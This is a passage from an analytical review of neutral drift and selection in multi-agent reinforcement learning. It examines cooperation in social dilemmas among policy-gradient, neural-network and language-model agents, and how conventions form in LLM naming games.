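The result is due to selection rather than drift, although random partners make the learning noisy. McAvoy and colleagues also solved an equation for an infinite population, in which the random effects of individual encounters average out. The solution closely matched the simulated payoffs for strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. Random partners are not always better, since fixed pairs earned more in a game where partners do best by choosing different actions.

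All of these agents had the same learning rate, yet they learned to cooperate, unlike Wolfe and Plotkin's agents with equal rates. The models differ in when they apply the rule that forgiveness cannot fall below zero, which may matter a great deal. McAvoy and colleagues apply it after each encounter, so an agent with zero forgiveness stays at zero when it meets a defector but becomes more forgiving when it meets a strong reciprocator. Wolfe and Plotkin average over all partners first, so many defectors can cancel the effect of a few reciprocators. The games and starting strategies also differ, and neither paper isolates the cause.

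In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) report similar benefits from random partners in games where the situation changes in response to the players' actions. They acknowledge that earlier Q-learning studies found widespread defection under random pairing, and suggest that this was due to the learning rule, single-round games and training that ended too soon.

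### Drift among 200,000 learners

Neutral drift is easier to see in games where a population can produce the same average behaviour in many ways. In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026) simulated 200,000 agents that met in random pairs and updated their policies after each single-round game. Some populations used plain policy gradients, while others used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which an agent predicts its partner's next learning step and takes it into account.

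In rock-paper-scissors, the plain learners split into three groups, one that nearly always played rock, one paper and one scissors. An earlier version of the study, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that agents first change strategy erratically as they meet different opponents, then become stuck near pure strategies because of how their policies turn preferences into probabilities.

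For example, after one encounter with a paper player, an agent that plays all three moves equally often raises its preference for scissors by 0.33. An agent that plays rock 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors raises it by only 0.01, although it has more to gain from switching to scissors. Random encounters can therefore move an agent to a pure strategy much faster than they can move it back.

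When the three groups are equally large, every move has the same expected payoff against the population. Individual encounters still push agents in one direction or another, so this movement is neutral drift. According to Bouteiller and colleagues, drift made the groups slightly unequal after about 4,000 steps, and selection then began to play a part. A few agents at a time switched to the move that beat the largest group, which created a new largest group and started a cycle in group sizes.

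The learning rate was 1, so large steps may also have contributed to the imbalance, as they do in the outward spirals of self-play. Letting each agent learn from the population average instead of one random opponent could separate this effect from that of sampling noise, because it would remove the noise but keep the step size.

LOLA agents all converged on the equal mixture, even in a population where 70% of agents were plain learners. Bouteiller and colleagues describe this as a loss of diversity. It also makes each agent harder to exploit, because a specialist is easy to exploit even when the population as a whole is balanced.

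In the hawk–dove game, the population split similarly but did not cycle. Most agents, including LOLA agents, moved towards pure hawk or pure dove, while the population's average behaviour stayed at the mixed equilibrium. Some agents had not settled after 10,000 steps. When the average is at equilibrium, all strategies earn the same payoff, so the population drifts harmlessly between different mixes of strategies, as in the earlier example of hawks, doves and coin-tossers.

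### Entropy regularisation

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) derives its effect for two agents that each learn a policy and an estimate of future reward. If two actions have equal value, only the bonus changes their probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities shrinks at a constant proportional rate, so a split of 90% and 10% moves steadily towards 50% each.

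Geng and colleagues applied the equations to a prisoner's dilemma with two states. Mutual cooperation leads to a prosperous state, where cooperation gives the partner a benefit $b_1$. Any defection leads to a degraded state with a smaller benefit $b_2$. Without the bonus, up to three outcomes are stable, depending on the weight $\gamma$ that agents give to future rewards:

- Defection in both states is always stable.
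- Cooperation in the prosperous state and defection in the degraded one is stable if $\gamma > c/b_1$.
- Cooperation in both states is stable if $(b_1 - b_2)/c > 1/\gamma$.

Pairs that start with little cooperation end in defection. In an example from Geng and colleagues, a moderate bonus made every starting point lead to cooperation, but also caused occasional defections. Too strong a bonus made the agents play at random. The improvement comes from a systematic pressure combined with selection, and the equations leave out sampling noise, so they cannot show neutral drift.

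The equations also update the policy in both states at the same speed, however rarely the agents visit one of them. As long as nobody defects, the agents never leave the prosperous state, so the two cooperative outcomes look identical and the policies for the degraded state are as untested as TFT's retaliation among cooperators. Agents that learn from experience would have few samples from the degraded state, and without a bonus for randomness their response to a defection could drift.

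## Experiments with neural-network and language-model agents

Agents built on neural networks often lose cooperation during training, but that alone is not evidence of drift. Direct evidence that drift had done harm would need four things:

- **A verified payoff tie.** The policies before and after the change must earn the same against each other and against themselves. If payoffs vary between games with a standard deviation of 1, pinning down a difference to within 0.01 takes about 38,000 games.
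- **Change that selection does not explain.** If researchers restart training several times from one saved policy, drift should take the runs in different directions. Selection, or a bias in the learning rule, should take them the same way.
- **Exploitability measured over time.** A new opponent has to train against each saved policy, not just the last one.
- **A control run.** Something should hold the tied behaviour in place, such as opponents who occasionally defect, and exploitability should then stay low.

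None of the experiments below meets all four conditions, and a limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no other experiment with large networks that does.

### Situations that training never visits

The most likely place to find such drift is in a network's response to events that no longer happen. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, derive how strongly reward acts on such a response. Let $x$ be the history of a game so far and $\pi(a\mid x)$ the probability of choosing action $a$ after it. At the current policy, a small increase in that probability changes their training objective $J$ at the rate

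$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(a\mid x)} = P(x)\,[Q(x,a) - \alpha],$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that play reaches $x$, $Q(x,a)$ is the expected future reward and $\alpha$ is the same for every action. When two tit-for-tat (TFT) players meet, $P(x)$ is zero for every history that contains a defection. Reward then has no direct effect on retaliation, just as it had almost none on the responders' plans for low offers in the ultimatum minigame.

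A neural network computes all its responses from the same parameters, so training on common histories can also change its response to rare ones. With a lookup table, retaliation would stay unchanged. Suppose an agent's log-odds of cooperating are $w_0$ after its partner cooperated and $w_0 + w_1$ after its partner defected. With $w_0 = 6$ and $w_1 = -10$, it cooperates 99.75% of the time after a cooperation and 1.8% of the time after a defection. Among cooperators, reward favours more reliable cooperation, which training can produce by raising $w_0$. Once $w_0$ reaches 10, with $w_1$ unchanged, the agent cooperates 99.995% of the time after a cooperation, but also 50% of the time after a defection. If cooperation gives the partner twice the payoff that the cooperator gives up, any further forgiveness makes it profitable to defect against this agent.

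That example is a calculation, not an experimental result. It also isn't strictly neutral drift, because the reward for reliable cooperation drives the change. Random errors in the updates to $w_0$ would produce a neutral version. Weis and colleagues do not measure what their networks do in unvisited histories. One of the language-model studies below records such responses, but its models' parameters were fixed, so the responses could not drift.

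### Training against a mixed pool

One remedy is to keep those situations in the training data. Weis and colleagues at Google trained agents to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each round paid both players 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection; if only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. Each learner was a recurrent network that could use the whole history of the game. It played half of its training games against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The learner had to infer from play which kind of opponent it faced.

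Weis and colleagues tested advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method, and their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict how games unfold and then favours actions with good predicted outcomes. Under both methods, learners came to cooperate with each other. Without the random opponents, or when the learners received information that identified their opponents, both methods led to mutual defection.

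Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation without appealing to drift. In their account, varied opponents teach an agent to adapt within a game, and another agent can exploit this by pressuring it into cooperating more than its share. When two agents meet that have both learned to apply this pressure, each pushes the other towards cooperation. They tested these steps separately, which makes the explanation more convincing than the final cooperation rates alone would.

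They did not test whether the pool also prevents drift, but a calculation from their payoffs suggests that it would break the tie between TFT and unconditional cooperation (ALLC). A random opponent cooperates half the time on average, so against the random pool ALLC earns 0 per round, TFT about 0.5 and unconditional defection (ALLD) 1. The table gives the average payoff if all the other learners play TFT.

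| Strategy | Games against learners only | Half of games against the random pool |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ALLC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ALLD | 0.02 | 0.51 |

With the pool, ALLC is no longer a neutral mutant, because it earns 0.25 less than TFT. So diversity keeps selection acting on retaliation in this case. But if random opponents made up more than about two thirds of the games, ALLD would earn more than TFT.

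The pool gives less protection against failures late in a game. If the learner keeps cooperating, a random opponent would first defect after ten rounds of cooperation in only about one training game in 440, and after fifty rounds in about one in 10,200. A mutant that retaliates early but forgives everything after round fifty is therefore almost neutral again. Shared parameters could help, since a network that has learned to retaliate in round five may well do the same in round sixty.

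PPI's second safeguard is that it keeps histories with defections in the training data throughout. In each of its 30 phases, the network starts again from random parameters and trains on all the games collected so far, including 200,000 between random strategies. Each phase adds 20,000 games, so the random-strategy games still make up about a quarter of the data at the end. This works more like a reference policy than like selection, because the network learns to predict the moves in those histories regardless of their payoff.

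The loss of cooperation that most resembles harmful drift happened without the pool, when A2C agents that had already learned to pressure others trained only against each other. Across five random seeds, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to training instability. Another possible explanation is that the agents' tendency to retaliate drifted while it went untested. This could be checked by testing policies saved before the relapse against a defector, but Weis and colleagues do not report such a test.

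Leagues already used mixed pools, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly add a strong reply to a mixture of earlier policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a new agent to beat frozen policies from these and other two-player methods. Almost all of these policies were harder to exploit than a policy trained as a single player, but the new agent eventually won more than half its games against each of them. The tests measured each policy's exploitability only once, so they can't show whether it rose while payoffs stayed level.

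### Collapse without a tie

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) offers a rival explanation for lost cooperation. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. All the agents shared one deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action. The network's only input was the last move of the agent and each neighbour. Agents chose less randomly as a temperature setting fell over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation for another 5,000 steps.

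Averaged over 30 random seeds, cooperation fell as exploration increased, and it fell most when the payoff for defecting was highest. The gap between the network's value estimates for cooperating and defecting also shrank towards zero, although the actual rewards still differed. In the runs where Weng and Lee measured the gap, defecting earned an agent 0.25 more per step than cooperating, whatever its neighbours did.

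At the temperature used for measurement, a gap of 0.01 between action values would lead an agent to choose the higher-valued action only 52.5% of the time. Some of the decline in cooperation may therefore come from nearly random choices rather than a learned preference for defection. Weng and Lee's threshold for collapse was 55% cooperation, only a little above the 50% that random choice would give.

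Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to two causes. The shared network has to learn from 900 agents in different surroundings, and its input doesn't include information about how much the agents are currently exploring. To test the first cause, they split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. The range of payoffs that supported cooperation then stopped shrinking at high exploration and partly recovered. But the grouped agents cooperated far less to begin with, so the cooperation threshold had to be lowered from 55% to 15%, which makes the comparison weak.

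The test of the second cause is more persuasive. When the network received both the exploration level and a measure of training progress, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. Neither signal was enough alone, and with only the exploration level, cooperation at high exploration was even lower than with neither signal. It is less clear how the two signals help, because the network trained on its latest 90,000 stored experiences. 900 agents produce that many in 100 steps, so both signals would have been almost constant within any batch.

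This study has control runs, but it has no payoff tie and does not measure exploitability. It also has no population of strategies that could drift, because all the agents in the main experiment follow the same policy.

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents stop cooperating because their partners are also learning and are therefore unpredictable. It studies the stag hunt, where two players earn 5 each if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone gets −5, and hunting hare always pays 2. Hunting stag pays more on average only if the partner hunts stag more than 70% of the time. The paper claims that a partner's exploration can push cooperation below this threshold, after which payoffs favour hare and cooperation does not return.

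Stag and hare have equal payoffs only when the partner hunts stag 70% of the time, and payoff differences push play away from that point on both sides. With a partner who hunts stag 90% of the time, stag yields 4 and hare yields 2. Cooperation could therefore collapse only if noise overcame selection, whereas selection does not oppose a population's drift from TFT to ALLC.

The evidence for the collapse is thin. Their formula for the probability of hunting stag is

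$$p(t) \approx p^* + \epsilon\,e^{-\lambda\delta t},$$

where $p^*$ is the 70% threshold and the other constants are positive. This expression falls towards the threshold but never crosses it. In the main experiment, the partner was not a second learner but a program that drew a new random mix of stag and hare at every step. A standard policy-gradient learner settled at about 63% stag, and in another test, ordinary learners kept cooperation above 90% even with 40% partner noise.

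It is also unclear whether these learners should have cooperated. If the random partner favoured neither action, it hunted stag half the time on average. At the payoffs above, the expected payoff would then be 0 for stag and 2 for hare, so a learner that switched to hare would be choosing the action with the higher expected payoff.

Ganguly and colleagues propose that an agent with an unpredictable partner make smaller updates after it hunts stag. With this change, agents hunted stag more than 92% of the time despite heavy noise. But the results are hard to interpret because the paper labels the same setting cautious in one place and risk-seeking in another.

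### Conventions among language models

In a naming game, two players win points by choosing the same name, no matter which one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used this game to study populations of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In the basic version, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both players gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games but did not mention a larger population. The order of the letters changed at random.

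All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested reached consensus, three of them by about the fifteenth population round. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a name.

A population that agrees on Q earns as much as one that agrees on M, but a player who chooses Q among M players loses 50 points instead of winning 100, so Q is not a neutral mutant. When the population is evenly split, players earn 25 points on average with either name. When 60% choose M, players earn an average of 40 points by choosing M and 10 by choosing Q. Chance can decide which name gets ahead, but after that, payoffs favour the more common name.

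Ashery and colleagues ran the two-name game 40 times with each model. By chance alone, each name should win about half the runs. The researchers called the more frequent winner the strong name. They also counted how many committed agents, which always chose the rival name, were needed to overturn an established consensus.

| Model | Runs won by the strong name | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong name | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak name |
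|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Chance alone cannot plausibly explain the three Llama results. Even a split as uneven as 36 to 4 would occur only about once in five million sets of 40 fair runs. Claude's result could be due to chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. A second Llama 3 result, in which F beat J in 24 of 40 runs, could also be due to chance. But 40 runs are too few to rule out a moderate bias. Reliably detecting a name that wins 60% of the time would take about 200 runs.

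The bias came from the models responding differently to equivalent histories, not from their first choices. Llama 3 picked its eventual winner, M, in only 48.7% of 5,000 first moves, yet M won every run. When a Llama 3.1 agent has failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chooses M next with probability 0.85. When the names are swapped throughout that history, it chooses Q with probability only 0.45. This is the kind of small systematic pressure that Binmore and Samuelson studied, and payoffs then amplify it.

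Ashery and colleagues also measured how Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 respond to every possible record of five two-name games, including records that never come up in play. The responses stayed the same because the models were not being trained. Repeating this measurement on a network that is still learning would show whether its responses to records that never come up in play change.

Chance seems to matter more when the models are closer to neutral. In the neutral naming game of *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), random sampling alone produced consensus, because agents treated arbitrary early choices as evidence and repeated them. Drift was weaker in larger populations, as in copying models. A weak bias was less likely to determine the outcome when agents adapted faster.

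Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results of Ashery and colleagues could equally come from what the models learned about such games in training. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that agents relying on memorised answers would ignore the game's history and converge on a predetermined symbol. Their original study also found biased outcomes when the names were random six-character strings, which the models are unlikely to have seen as names in a game. A model could still have learned from its training data that copying a partner helps reach agreement, which would help explain why populations agree but not why they favour one random string over another.

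The tests with committed agents also show why a control without them matters when a population changes against payoffs. Llama 3.1 populations that started with everyone choosing Q switched to M without any committed agents, even though the first agent to switch would expect to lose 50 points instead of winning 100. Neither selection nor neutral drift can explain the switch, because it goes against a payoff difference. Populations that started on M stayed there apart from minor fluctuations, which points to the model's bias towards M.

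When everyone in a population chooses the same name, a newcomer earns most by choosing it too, so exploitability, in the sense used for the prisoner's dilemma, is still zero whichever name the population settles on. The committed agents changed the convention by accepting losses until the others followed.
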